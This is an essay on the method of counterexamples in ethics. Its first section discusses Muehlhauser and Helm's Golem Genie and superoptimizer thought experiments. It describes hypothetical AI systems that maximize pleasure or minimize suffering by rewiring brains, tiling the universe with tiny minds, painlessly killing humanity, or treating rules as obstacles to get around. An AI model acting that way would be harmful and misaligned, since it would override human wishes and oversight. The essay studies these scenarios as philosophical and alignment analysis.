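# Extreme Optimization and the Method of Counterexamples in Ethics

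## The Golem Genie: moral theories handed to a powerful machine

Moral philosophers usually test a general theory of right and wrong by the method of counterexamples. They describe a possible case, work out what the theory implies about it, and compare that with a considered judgement, which is a moral verdict that survives reflection. If the two conflict, the case is a counterexample. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study what happens under extreme optimization, when a very capable system pursues a goal as far as it can. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, test a goal by imagining such a system pursuing it.

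Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use both methods in their book chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They ask what would follow if someone gave a theory from moral philosophy to a machine powerful enough to remake the world. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Eden, Moor and colleagues printed the chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", with a hostile reply. The chapter examines the hope that an AI that might become too strong to stop could be programmed beforehand to want what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm grant that this may be the only lasting solution, but they deny that anyone yet knows what to program.

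### Theories, objectives and optimizers

A moral theory is a systematic account of morality, with principles general enough to cover many cases. Julia Driver, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), treats common-sense moral judgements as the standard for evaluating such theories, though she adds that these judgements often conflict and that theorists hope to resolve the conflicts.

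Classic utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, combines several claims that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong separates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. One is that an act is right if and only if it yields a greater balance of good over bad than any other available act. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum across everyone rather than the average per person. Ten people with 8 units of pleasure each have a total of 80, while a hundred people with 1 unit each have a total of 100, so the total view favours the larger group although its members are much worse off. This matters a lot once an agent can create minds as well as please existing ones.

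Deontological theories are built on duties or rules. A deontologist can hold that a promise is binding in itself, whereas for a utilitarian it matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it, such as the disappointment of someone who relied on it.

The remaining terms come from the study of optimization. An objective is the rule or function that a system uses to rank outcomes or plans and tries to score highly on. An optimizer is any agent or process, not only a machine, that searches its options for those that score highest on an objective. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, in a chapter of the volume that Eden and colleagues edited, count markets, human organizations and biological evolution as optimization processes. The feasible set is the set of outcomes an optimizer can bring about, and it grows with the optimizer's power. If U(x) is the score of outcome x and F is the feasible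 set, a perfect optimizer picks an outcome x* in F such that U(x*) ≥ U(x) for every x in F.

More power enlarges F but does not change U. Suppose a city official ranks plans by total pleasure and can build either a park, which scores 40, or a clinic, which scores 60. The official builds the clinic. If the official then gains a device that rewires every brain in the city for permanent bliss and scores 10,000, the official, using the same ranking, switches it on. The theory always ranked the device above the clinic, but this had no practical effect while nobody had one. Act utilitarianism works this way because it defines the right act as the best one available, so a utilitarian's duties change with what he or she can do.

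### From the merry-go-round to the genie

Muehlhauser and Helm begin with the definition of knowledge. After Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to "justified true belief" in 1963, each new definition met a new counterexample, and the philosopher Brian Weatherson named the result the "analysis of knowledge merry go round". They see much the same pattern in moral theory. Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that a person should plug into a machine that stimulates pleasure. A theory on which promises bind absolutely implies that someone on the way to a lunch appointment should not stop to help the victim of a car crash. When philosophers refine a theory to handle such cases, other philosophers find subtler counterexamples.

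Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from the "moral theory merry-go-round" that nobody has yet found a theory that would produce a universe people want if someone implemented it everywhere. They don't discuss whether the merry-go-round could also be a reason for scepticism about morality, or about the habit of testing definitions against cases. Moral philosophers usually ask whether a theory is correct, and use its fit with considered judgements as evidence, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm ask the more practical question of how things would turn out if something carried the theory through.

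To make the question vivid, they imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that appears and promises to return in fifty years, when somebody must give it a consistent set of moral principles covering every possible situation. It will then enforce those principles with great precision throughout the observable universe until the end of time. If nobody gives it instructions, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone puts to it. Nobody can correct it afterwards. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its owner tells it, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

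Given hedonistic utilitarianism, this genie gathers all available resources and fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible in an endless loop. Suppose that a mind of kind i uses c_i units of matter and energy to run and enjoys p_i units of pleasure. To get the greatest total pleasure from a fixed stock of resources, the genie should use the whole stock on whichever kind has the highest ratio of p_i to c_i. Human beings are unlikely to have the highest ratio, because they need bodies and houses and are mildly bored for long stretches. Using part of the stock on a second kind of mind with a lower ratio would reduce the total, so the genie has no reason to create variety.

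Muehlhauser and Helm trace the danger to two properties of the genie, superpower and literalness. Its superpower lets it reshape reality on an unprecedented scale, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected and could create the universe of tiny minds. The genie is also literal and recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, so it does not read a tacit "within reason" into its orders and acts in ways that violate what people feel to be common sense.

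Literalness matters when the wording of an instruction leaves out part of what its author meant. It makes very little difference for hedonism in its exact form, though, because the theory ranks a universe full of small ecstatic minds first. Someone who understood the theory perfectly and carried it out in full would also create that universe.

The genie stands for a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm take up the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and ends up far beyond human control. They call such a machine a "machine superoptimizer" and its ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments "optimization power". They avoid the word "intelligence" because people associate it with honesty, modesty and other good traits. A superoptimizer that aims to maximize the number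 of paperclips will be very good at producing them, but its skill is no reason to expect that it will one day decide it has enough or be persuaded by a moral argument. Muehlhauser and Helm describe human common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that a designed mind may lack.

The idea developed in earlier work. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) went through the many "free variables" of consequentialism, where intuitions conflict about the right setting, and considered the special problems of machines designed to implement such a theory. In *Book Draft: "Ethics and Superintelligence"* (2011), Muehlhauser planned a chapter on how a single dominant AI would produce very different worlds depending on the moral theory behind its goals.

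### The superoptimizer test

Muehlhauser and Helm first consider a machine that maximizes pleasure. A programmer would have to define pleasure precisely, so they try two definitions. The first comes from neuroscientists, who now think of pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain, the hedonic hotspots, add to a sensation. A superoptimizer using this definition could apply the maximum gloss to every human sensation, or it could rebuild human brains so that the gloss attaches to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying immobile on the ground. The second, broader definition counts anything that functions as a reward signal, in a brain or in a digital mind. A machine using it could cover its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it can. People recoil from these worlds, and Muehlhauser and Helm infer that people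 value other things besides pleasure.

The reward signal case is weak evidence for that inference. A hedonist can dismiss it because a circuit that increases a number may feel nothing, in which case the machine hasn't maximized pleasure. The world of maximum gloss is much harder to dismiss because, by hypothesis, everyone in it enjoys everything. A hedonist who dislikes that world has to say what is missing. Muehlhauser and Helm conflate an objection to definitions with an objection to the theory. A moral philosopher who will never program anything can leave the definitions to engineers, but must still defend the theory.

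Negative utilitarianism holds that one should minimize suffering. A powerful machine that followed it would find a painless way to kill all humans, an implication R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958.

Preference utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that best fulfils what people want. Sinnott-Armstrong explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy why this helps them answer the pleasure machine objection. Most people want real friends and real accomplishments, and a deluded person attached to a machine has neither. Muehlhauser and Helm preserve this advantage by counting a desire as satisfied only if the desired thing really happens. Their superoptimizer gets around it by changing the desires. It could build and maintain a planet-wide utopia that caters to everything people now prefer, or it could rewire people to reach complete satisfaction while lying quietly on the ground.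 Muehlhauser and Helm expect the rewiring to score higher on desire satisfaction.

They give two reasons. First, individual people have incoherent preferences, and no world can satisfy someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, people's desires conflict, as when two competitors both want to win the same contest. A machine can remove both obstacles by changing what people want. David Chalmers, whom they quote, had warned of an AI that ensures that "our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

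The argument's success depends on which desires count. If only the desires that exist at the moment of satisfaction count, rewiring the population is a great success. But it is an enormous loss on a version of the theory that gives weight to the desires people have now, because nearly everyone now wants not to be turned into a contented body on the floor. Muehlhauser and Helm do not distinguish these versions, and their argument works only against the first. It is still a real objection to that version, and one that the familiar story of the pleasure machine does not provide.

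They think rules work no better. A superoptimizer would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle to get around. A rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs a definition of harm, which raises the same difficulties as pleasure. They also reject the proposal that a machine learn ethics from examples, retelling Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's story of an army project to train a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows instead. A machine that learns morality from cases might pick up the wrong principle in the same way, and a very powerful one would soon create circumstances unlike any in its training.

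Muehlhauser and Helm call their cases "intuition pumps", Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that draw out an intuitive response, and admit that they cannot show that every existing moral theory would go badly wrong. They list thirteen kinds of theory they have no space to discuss, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories, contractarian theories and W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, and invite readers to put these through the "machine superoptimizer test" themselves. In a footnote they predict that Kantian ethics will fail the test. The worked cases cover three theories about welfare, each of which requires the agent to maximize or minimize one quantity. The sample is small, and it favours their conclusion because theories of this form give an optimizer the most direct route to an extreme.

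They turn to psychology and neuroscience for stronger evidence. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Findings like this suggest that people are poor at identifying their own values, which makes those values hard to write down. But the findings have no bearing on whether hedonism, once written down, is good to maximize.

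Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a refined version of desire satisfaction, based on what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". They raise the hard questions of whose values to extrapolate, by what procedure, whether the results would converge, and whether the process could run without unacceptable harm. But they never test the theory by imagining a superoptimizer applying it, as they do for pleasure.

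In the hostile reply in the Eden and colleagues volume, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú accepts the term "superoptimizer" but none of what the chapter says about ethics. He thinks that cultures decide their moral codes and that there are no true values to discover. He adds that emotions depend on bodies, so machines with different bodies would have their own ethics. For the cases of pleasure and suffering, Muehlhauser and Helm's argument does not depend on the universal moral truth that Vallverdú denies. It requires only the much weaker claim that almost nobody, in any culture, would want the world the machine produces.

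### Danaher's reconstruction

In 2013 the philosopher John Danaher restated Muehlhauser and Helm's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, which they had not done themselves, in a two-part series on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In the first part he extracts what he calls the Doomsday Argument. Its first premise is that an entity vastly more powerful than humans, with goals that undermine theirs, would probably bring them to ruin. The second is that a superhuman AI, or "AI+", is likely to have both that power and such goals. The conclusion is that ruin is likely if such an AI exists.

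The "naive response" is to give the AI+ our own values. Danaher finds this hopelessly ambiguous because "our" values include those of many violent and self-destructive people, so he substitutes the best available moral values or rules. The revised response claims that programmers could install such a morality without too much difficulty, and that an AI+ that had it would not be "unfriendly", meaning that it would not lead to disastrous or unwelcome consequences.

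In the second part, also published by the IEET, Danaher uses the material on counterexamples to attack the claim about friendliness. Continuing his numbering, and in slightly different words, the argument runs:

- (8) If strict adherence to the best available moral values or rules has disastrous implications, an AI+ will probably create a world in which those implications come true.
- (9) Strict adherence to the best available accounts does have at least one disastrous implication.
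- (10) So an AI+ is likely to be unfriendly even if it has the best available morality.

Superpower and literalness support premise (8), and the counterexamples support premise (9). Danaher concedes that nobody could establish (9) for every existing or future theory, but he thinks a representative sample is enough, since the aim is only to show that the naive response is naive. That seems fair for the theories about welfare but is less clear for the others. If a theory requires leaving a crash victim by the road to be on time for lunch, that terrible verdict is a good reason to reject it. But (9) is about disasters, and a universe in which everyone keeps every promise might be tolerable despite some awful episodes.

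Danaher is more doubtful about (8). He says he does not know enough about programming to judge whether literalness is realistic, and he mentions the critic Alexander Kruel, whose writings suggest to him that developers would abandon a system that did counterintuitive things when following its rules. This reply works only if the counterintuitive behaviour appears early. A machine that maximizes pleasure with a small feasible set behaves like the official who builds the clinic, so its developers see no reason to object.

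Another difficulty with (8), which Danaher does not raise, is that a theory can have a disastrous implication in some possible case without giving anyone a reason to bring that case about. The hedonistic machine would try to create the universe of tiny minds because that outcome scores highest, but a machine that keeps its promises has no reason to cause car crashes on the way to lunch. The step from "this theory implies something terrible" to "this machine will do something terrible" is therefore short for the hedonistic machine, but for the promise-keeping machine it needs an argument about how often the bad case would arise by itself. Neither Danaher nor Muehlhauser and Helm supply one.

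Danaher ends by noting that philosophers tend to count a theory as a failure unless it is intuitively compelling in all possible worlds, which is why they take far-fetched counterexamples so seriously. Writers who warn of AI disaster apply a similarly severe standard. One defence he sketches is that a vastly powerful AI might eventually be able to realize every physically possible world, so people would have to rule out trouble in all of them. He leaves open whether the standard is justified, and notes that critics tend to find such speculation too fanciful.

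Some early readers questioned whether the story of the genie was useful. When Muehlhauser asked for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, one reader called the genie "forced", and another observed that it disappears almost as soon as the paper starts to test particular theories. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, a 2015 case by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper for a student ethics competition, kept the machines that maximize pleasure and minimize suffering but left out the genie. The superoptimizer can plainly serve the same purpose as the genie. It is harder to say whether either adds anything to the pleasure machine and Smart's painless extinction. Either the Golem Genie makes a new demand on moral theories, which a theory might fail even after surviving the philosophers' usual cases, or it is a vivid way to present counterexamples that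 philosophers already had.

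## What a counterexample shows about a moral theory

Philosophers disagree about how much a counterexample proves, and the answer affects what the Golem Genie could add to a counterexample. In the method of counterexamples, a theorist proposes that all Fs are Gs, and a critic describes a possible case that seems to be an F but not a G. For act utilitarianism, the Fs are the acts with the best results and the Gs are the right acts. The theorist's claim covers possible acts as well as actual ones, so the critic can invent the case.

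The standard example is one of Gettier's cases against defining knowledge as justified true belief. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but nearly every philosopher who hears the story judges that he lacks knowledge, because he is right by luck.

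The argument from the story to the conclusion has two premises. Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, sets it out as modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not T" from "if T, then J" and "not J". If knowledge is justified true belief, then Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith does not know this. Therefore knowledge is not justified true belief.

Mizrahi objects that the argument has a hidden assumption, A, that intuitive judgements about imaginary cases are a good way to find out the truth. He adds A to the theory in the first premise, which changes the conclusion to "either T is false or A is false". He draws a comparison with the opponents of Copernicus, who argued that if the Earth moved, the stars would appear to shift, and they saw no shift. They had assumed that the stars were near enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye.

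But A supports the second premise, that Smith does not know, and does not belong in the first. The theory implies that Smith knows, even if nobody's intuitions are reliable. With A supporting the second premise, the argument is valid and its conclusion is simply that the theory is false, though nobody has to accept that conclusion without a reason to trust the judgement about Smith. Mizrahi puts the burden of proof on those who use the method, just as Galileo had to show that his telescope was reliable before using it against Ptolemy's astronomy.

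### Four responses to the sheriff

Suppose a mob will riot and kill several people unless the sheriff hangs somebody for a crime. The sheriff can hang a man he knows to be innocent, and nobody will ever find out. Hanging him does more good than any alternative, so act utilitarianism implies that it is right, but almost everyone judges that it is wrong.

A utilitarian can abandon the theory and conclude that rightness depends on something besides good results. She can revise it, for example by saying that right acts follow the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, and that those rules forbid hanging the innocent. She can deny that the theory implies the sheriff should hang the man, arguing that sheriffs can't keep such secrets and that exposure would ruin trust in the courts. Or she can accept that he should, which philosophers often call biting the bullet.

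In Mizrahi's terms, a utilitarian who denies that her theory has the implication disputes "if T, then J", while one who accepts the implication disputes "not J". A utilitarian who abandons or revises her theory grants both premises, and a revised theory must be tested against new cases.

Denial works when the critic has overlooked something, such as the long-term effects on the courts. It rarely ends the dispute, because the critic can stipulate the difficulty away. If the utilitarian says that the truth might come out, the critic adds that the only other witness has just died. If she says that the sheriff can't be sure of the riot, the critic stipulates that he is sure. Each stipulation removes one of the utilitarian's replies, but it also makes the case less like anything anyone has experienced. The two sides must then argue about whether judgements about such a case should be trusted at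 all.

### Weatherson on true theories with counterexamples

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that counterexamples do not refute theories outright. He defines a counterexample to the theory that all Fs are Gs as a possible situation in which most people have an intuition that some particular thing is an F but not a G. A true theory can have counterexamples because intuitions can be false, so accepting a counterintuitive implication need not be mere stubbornness.

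Weatherson uses "intuition" to mean how a matter seems to someone who thinks about it, which may differ from what that person believes. For example, one axiom of Gottlob Frege's logic still seems true to people who know that it is false. Weatherson observes that utilitarians rarely deny that punishing the innocent seems wrong. They say that in certain rare cases it seems wrong but isn't. Even a considered judgement can be false. Slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years, including some who must have thought about it.

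Weatherson also takes up the philosopher Robert Cummins's complaint that nobody can calibrate intuition. Astronomers could calibrate Galileo's telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then going to look at them. Ernest Sosa replied that nobody can calibrate perception as a whole either. Weatherson thinks the comparison fails because people can check sight against touch, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that people could check against one another.

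He therefore judges a theory by four criteria, and fit with intuitions about cases is only one of them. Strong intuitions count for more than weak ones, and a theory that contradicted nearly all of them would be false for that reason, however systematic it was. The theory that everyone knows every truth is an example. A theory must also avoid unacceptable general consequences. An account of good decisions would fail this test if the best choice changed whenever someone redescribed the same options, even if the account matched more intuitions about cases than its rivals. Finally, a theory should be simple, and it should pick out something theoretically important, as the biologists' category of fish does by leaving out whales.

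Good results on the other criteria can outweigh a bad result on cases. Weatherson thinks it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that philosophers should keep the justified-true-belief theory and reject the intuition about Smith. A counterexample also counts less against a theory if the theorist can explain why a false intuition is attractive. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought that an innocent act such as scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. On Paul Grice's account of conversation, people seldom bother to call an act voluntary unless something about it is suspicious, so the word sounds odd here even though it applies.

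On these criteria, the sheriff case is a serious but not decisive problem for utilitarianism. The intuition against hanging the innocent person is strong, but the theory is simple and systematic. Weatherson remarks that it would be good news for utilitarians if no plausible rival had "any reasonable degree of systematicity". Whether a case should lead us to reject the theory therefore depends partly on the available alternatives.

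Moral philosophers already behave more or less like this. Cases like the sheriff embarrass utilitarians, but philosophers rarely treat them as immediately fatal. In epistemology, by contrast, Weatherson finds that philosophers almost universally assume that intuition defeats theory, and Robert Shope's survey of the field contains dozens of accounts that critics rejected because of a single case. Weatherson thinks the epistemologists are usually the ones making the mistake. The difference he observes also weakens Muehlhauser and Helm's picture of moral theory as another cycle of counterexamples and replacement theories, because many utilitarians kept their theory and accepted its verdict.

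Weatherson adds that many people think an obscure or fantastic counterexample is less damaging than an ordinary one. Some philosophers call such cases "spoils to the victor", meaning that whichever theory wins on other grounds may decide them. He reports this view without arguing for it. The view gives no reason to discount Gettier's story, since people apply for jobs and carry coins every day.

### Williamson on errors that everyone makes

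Williamson (2024), in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, shares Weatherson's suspicion and proposes an explanation for the false intuitions. In a draft of one chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson, 2023), he imagines scientists who permanently discard a theory as soon as anyone reports an observation against it. If they ever find a true theory, a mistaken observation will probably make them discard it eventually. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call such a method "error-fragile", because one error can have catastrophic effects. Williamson thinks that many philosophers use thought experiments in an uncomfortably similar way.

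The risk of relying on a mistaken verdict grows with the number of cases. Suppose that a branch of philosophy relies on sixty verdicts, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being correct. The chance that all sixty are correct is 0.95^60, or less than 5 percent. A theory that fits every verdict is then almost certain to fit at least one mistake. Theorists who insist on such a fit make the error Williamson calls overfitting.

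Philosophers do guard against personal quirks, since they normally accept a verdict only if most people working on the subject find it persuasive themselves. Mizrahi doubts that this is enough, and cites surveys in which verdicts on Gettier cases varied between cultures. Williamson replies that in later studies with better controls, lay people have mostly agreed with philosophers. But he doesn't think that agreement settles much, because everyone may be making the same mistake. Laboratories that repeat an experiment with a hidden design flaw will likewise all get the same wrong result.

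Such mistakes, he argues, come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that people often follow without noticing, such as sniffing food to see whether it has gone bad. In Williamson (2023), *Heuristics*, the example closest to ethics is the habit of weighing reasons as if on a pair of scales. Suppose that someone draws a number from 1 to 12 at random, and a player wins $100 by guessing correctly whether it is even or odd. A trustworthy informant tells the player that the number is 2, 4, 6 or 7. Three of these four are even, which is a good reason to guess "even". Another trustworthy informant says that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which is an equally good reason. The number must be 7, the only one on both lists, so the correct guess is "odd". A player who weighed the two reasons as if on scales would instead find a stronger case for "even" than either reason makes alone.

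Williamson calls the misleading results that heuristics produce "fool's counterexamples", by analogy with fool's gold. Weatherson's use of "counterexample" includes them, and the two differ here only in terminology. Neither is a sceptic. Williamson points out that eyesight also relies on heuristics and produces illusions, and nobody concludes that people can't see.

It is unclear how far this helps the utilitarian. The heuristics Williamson summarizes in his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* concern small changes, conditional sentences, reports of what people say and believe, and the weighing of reasons. His critics in the symposium, Kit Fine and Harvey Lederman, dispute his views on meaning and belief. To apply his argument to the sheriff case, a utilitarian would have to identify the heuristic behind the judgement that the hanging is wrong, and offer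 some reason to think it gives a mistaken verdict there.

In a review of Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Daniel Greco (2025) describes Williamson as a "paradigmatic bullet biter", known for holding that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not. In a separate essay, *Biting Bullets*, Greco contrasts such philosophers with moral particularists, who think that there are no defensible moral principles. A particularist can judge each case individually and never has to accept a verdict she dislikes, but she has no general principle to explain her verdicts. Greco takes Williamson's point to be that anyone who wants explanations must accept some unwelcome verdicts.

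Leiter (2025) started a discussion of the review among philosophers when he asked his readers about it in *Williamson “the bullet-biter”*. One commenter objected that a theory of language has to explain robust patterns of use and shouldn't dismiss them as mass mistakes, but was less sure that this holds in metaphysics. Ethics seems to fall in between. If everyone called hanging the innocent "wrong" in all circumstances, that would be some evidence about what the word means. But people can understand the word and still misjudge what is wrong, as the defenders of slavery did.

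Another commenter recommended agnosticism. A geometer who doubts Euclid's parallel postulate but knows of no other geometry need not accept Euclid's. She can wait until somebody works out an alternative. Likewise, a philosopher who can't believe what utilitarianism implies about the sheriff need not accept it just because she knows of no better theory. This makes Weatherson's argument somewhat less favorable to utilitarians, since a theory can be the best available and still not deserve belief. Agnosticism is less useful to a sheriff facing a mob, who has to act before anyone finds a better theory.

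### The dispute over far-fetched cases

R. M. Hare had already offered an explanation of the judgement about the sheriff. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978) divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and not lying, which they learned growing up and feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, counting each person's position as if it were their own. Hare's "archangel", who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, would need only critical thinking. Human beings have too little time and deceive themselves too easily in their own favour, so they need principles, and they should use critical thinking to choose them.

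Hare thinks it is unsound to reject such a principle because somebody can imagine a case where it gives a terrible result. He compares the rule of always wearing a seat belt. In some crashes, a belt traps an unconscious driver in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, he says, it is rational to wear one. That conclusion also depends on the size of the effects. If a belt prevented 1 unit of harm in each of 95 collisions and added 30 units in each of the other 5, wearing one would cause 55 more units of harm than it prevented. Hare's general rule allows for this, because it requires people to balance the size of the effects against their probability.

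Hare finds a complementary mistake in the argument from the sheriff. Decent people recoil from hanging an innocent man, and he is glad that they do, because the reaction leads them to act well in the cases they are likely to meet. But the critic has chosen a case in which the usual facts don't hold. People predictably still recoil, and on Hare's view their reaction is no evidence that the hanging would be wrong. This is the kind of explanation Weatherson asks for. It also supplies something like the missing heuristic, although Hare dislikes calling moral principles "rules of thumb", because engineers can break a rule of thumb without feeling guilty.

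The two halves of Hare's argument support different conclusions. The seat belt example shows that rare cases matter little when people choose a principle to teach and live by. Hare instead places utilitarianism at the critical level, where a judgement has to hold for every precisely similar situation, including merely possible ones, so he can't defend its verdict on the sheriff by saying that such sheriffs are rare. He has to argue that people's reactions to rare cases are poor evidence.

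That defence works only for someone who has another reason to be a utilitarian. Hare believes he has one, because he derives the theory from the logic of moral words and appeals only to linguistic intuitions. Other utilitarians start from cases, such as Peter Singer's example, which Greco mentions, of a drowning child whom a passer-by could save. A philosopher who trusts her reaction to the child can't dismiss her reaction to the sheriff merely because she was brought up to have it, since she was brought up to have both. She would have to show that the sheriff's situation is further than the child's from the ones in which she learned to judge.

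*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) defends fanciful cases against the philosopher Guy Crain's complaint that they look nothing like real decisions. It argues that a critic uses such a case to test a particular belief, not to model a decision. Researchers likewise use a controlled trial to test a drug, and doctors don't reject the trial because it doesn't resemble a consultation. Judith Jarvis Thomson's surgeon, who could cut up one healthy person and use his organs to save five patients, tests the belief that people may kill one to save five. Someone who held that belief and condemns the surgeon has learned that the belief needs to change, even if she will never face a choice like the surgeon's.

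They also argue that extreme cases can make ordinary ones clearer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, though many people think it makes no difference. With a hundred doors, of which the host opens ninety-eight, the advantage is obvious, and switching wins 99 times in 100. The analogy makes extreme cases in ethics look a little more reliable than they are, because anyone who doubts the answer about the doors can calculate it or play the game a few hundred times, but there is no such way to check a judgment about the surgeon.

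Stoner and Swartwood accept that individual cases can fail. Some include stipulations that readers can't really imagine, and others draw a reaction that depends on how the author framed the story. The sheriff case may have the first problem. A reader can accept the words "nobody will ever find out" and still picture an ordinary town, where somebody would find out.

Stoner and Swartwood are closer to Hare on torture than the titles suggest. The story of a ticking bomb, which the authorities can find only by torturing a prisoner, shows that hardly anyone believes on reflection that torture is always wrong in principle. Stoner and Swartwood call it a "gross abuse" of the story to conclude that governments should have the option of torture. One possible case is enough to refute the claim that torture is always wrong, but a government policy has to suit the situations governments will actually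 face, so it matters a great deal how often ticking bombs occur, just as the frequency of burning cars matters for seat belts.

A moral theory is a claim of the first sort. The method of counterexamples tests whether it is true of all possible cases, however unlikely, which is the severe standard that Danaher noticed. Utilitarians have a reason to accept that standard. If producing the best balance of good over bad is what makes an act right, it should do so wherever an act has that feature, including in a town where the secret is perfectly kept. A utilitarian could restrict her theory to cases that people are likely to meet, and the sheriff case would no longer count against it, but she would then have to explain why the feature stops making acts right in unusual circumstances. Without the restriction, the theory is false if the hanging really is wrong, no matter how rarely sheriffs face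 that choice.

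## Thought experiments that already push a theory to its limit

The sheriff who hangs an innocent man needs only ordinary means and secrecy. Philosophers also use far more extreme cases against utilitarian theories, involving a weapon that can end humanity, a machine that supplies any experience, a creature with a boundless capacity for happiness, and a population of trillions. A few of these cases closely resemble the Golem Genie. In some, a powerful agent carries out a theory, while in others nobody acts.

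### Smart's benevolent world-exploder

Karl Popper proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), Smart replied by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die of other causes. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so on Popper's principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart assumed that readers would find this wicked.

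The ruler doesn't have to estimate how much people suffer, because no policy can do better than destruction. Suffering can't fall below zero, and a world without people contains no human suffering. Any policy that leaves even one person alive with a toothache does worse. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes a variant called "Paradise with Suffering", in which life has become wonderful except for some mild and brief discomfort, and the theory still implies that killing everyone is right. Knutsson also traces the argument back to 1955, when Ingemar Hedenius used it in Swedish against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

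Smart also argued against negative utilitarianism without using the weapon. He pointed out that, by negative utilitarian standards, an ordinary painless murder would benefit its victim, and even a painful one might, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh a brief stabbing. But an ordinary murder also causes relatives to grieve and everyone else to become afraid. To set these side effects aside, Smart had to treat grief as irrational and imagine a state that licenses killings. The weapon makes this unnecessary, since it leaves nobody to grieve or be afraid. The ruler's enormous power thus serves the same purpose as the stipulations in the sheriff case.

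Popper had two other principles, which Smart shortened to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who blows up the world presumably violates the second. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and after the explosion there is no long run. He added that anyone who took the principle about suffering seriously should let it override the others. This second answer is weaker, because a person can take several principles seriously without ranking one above the rest. If the judgement about the ruler is correct, Smart's case refutes negative utilitarianism as a complete theory, but not every view that gives the relief of suffering a special place.

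Smart thought that traditional utilitarians did better here, because they could count the happiness that the weapon would destroy. That defence works if the ruler can only destroy humanity or spare it, but Knutsson adds the option of replacing it. Suppose that the human future would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 300 of suffering, and that the ruler could painlessly kill everyone and create other beings whose future would contain 1,500 units of happiness and 600 of suffering. The balance of happiness over suffering would rise from 700 to 900, so a traditional utilitarian must replace us, while a negative utilitarian must not, because suffering would double. Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind give nobody a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative version. The example at least shows that traditional utilitarianism can also require killing everyone once the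 ruler has more options.

Knutsson also asks whether killing everyone would ever minimize suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering and nobody could help them. Sentient life might evolve again. Had humans survived, they might have reduced suffering elsewhere in the universe or spread it there. These complications hardly affect Smart's objection, since he needs only one possible case in which the weapon works as described. They matter much more to anyone predicting what a real negative utilitarian would do. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Smart to support such a prediction about a machine that minimizes human suffering, although he offered his ruler only as an objection to a theory.

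### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. He asked whether she should plug in for life. He was arguing against hedonism as an account of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person who lives it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument applies equally well to any theory on which only mental states matter to well-being.

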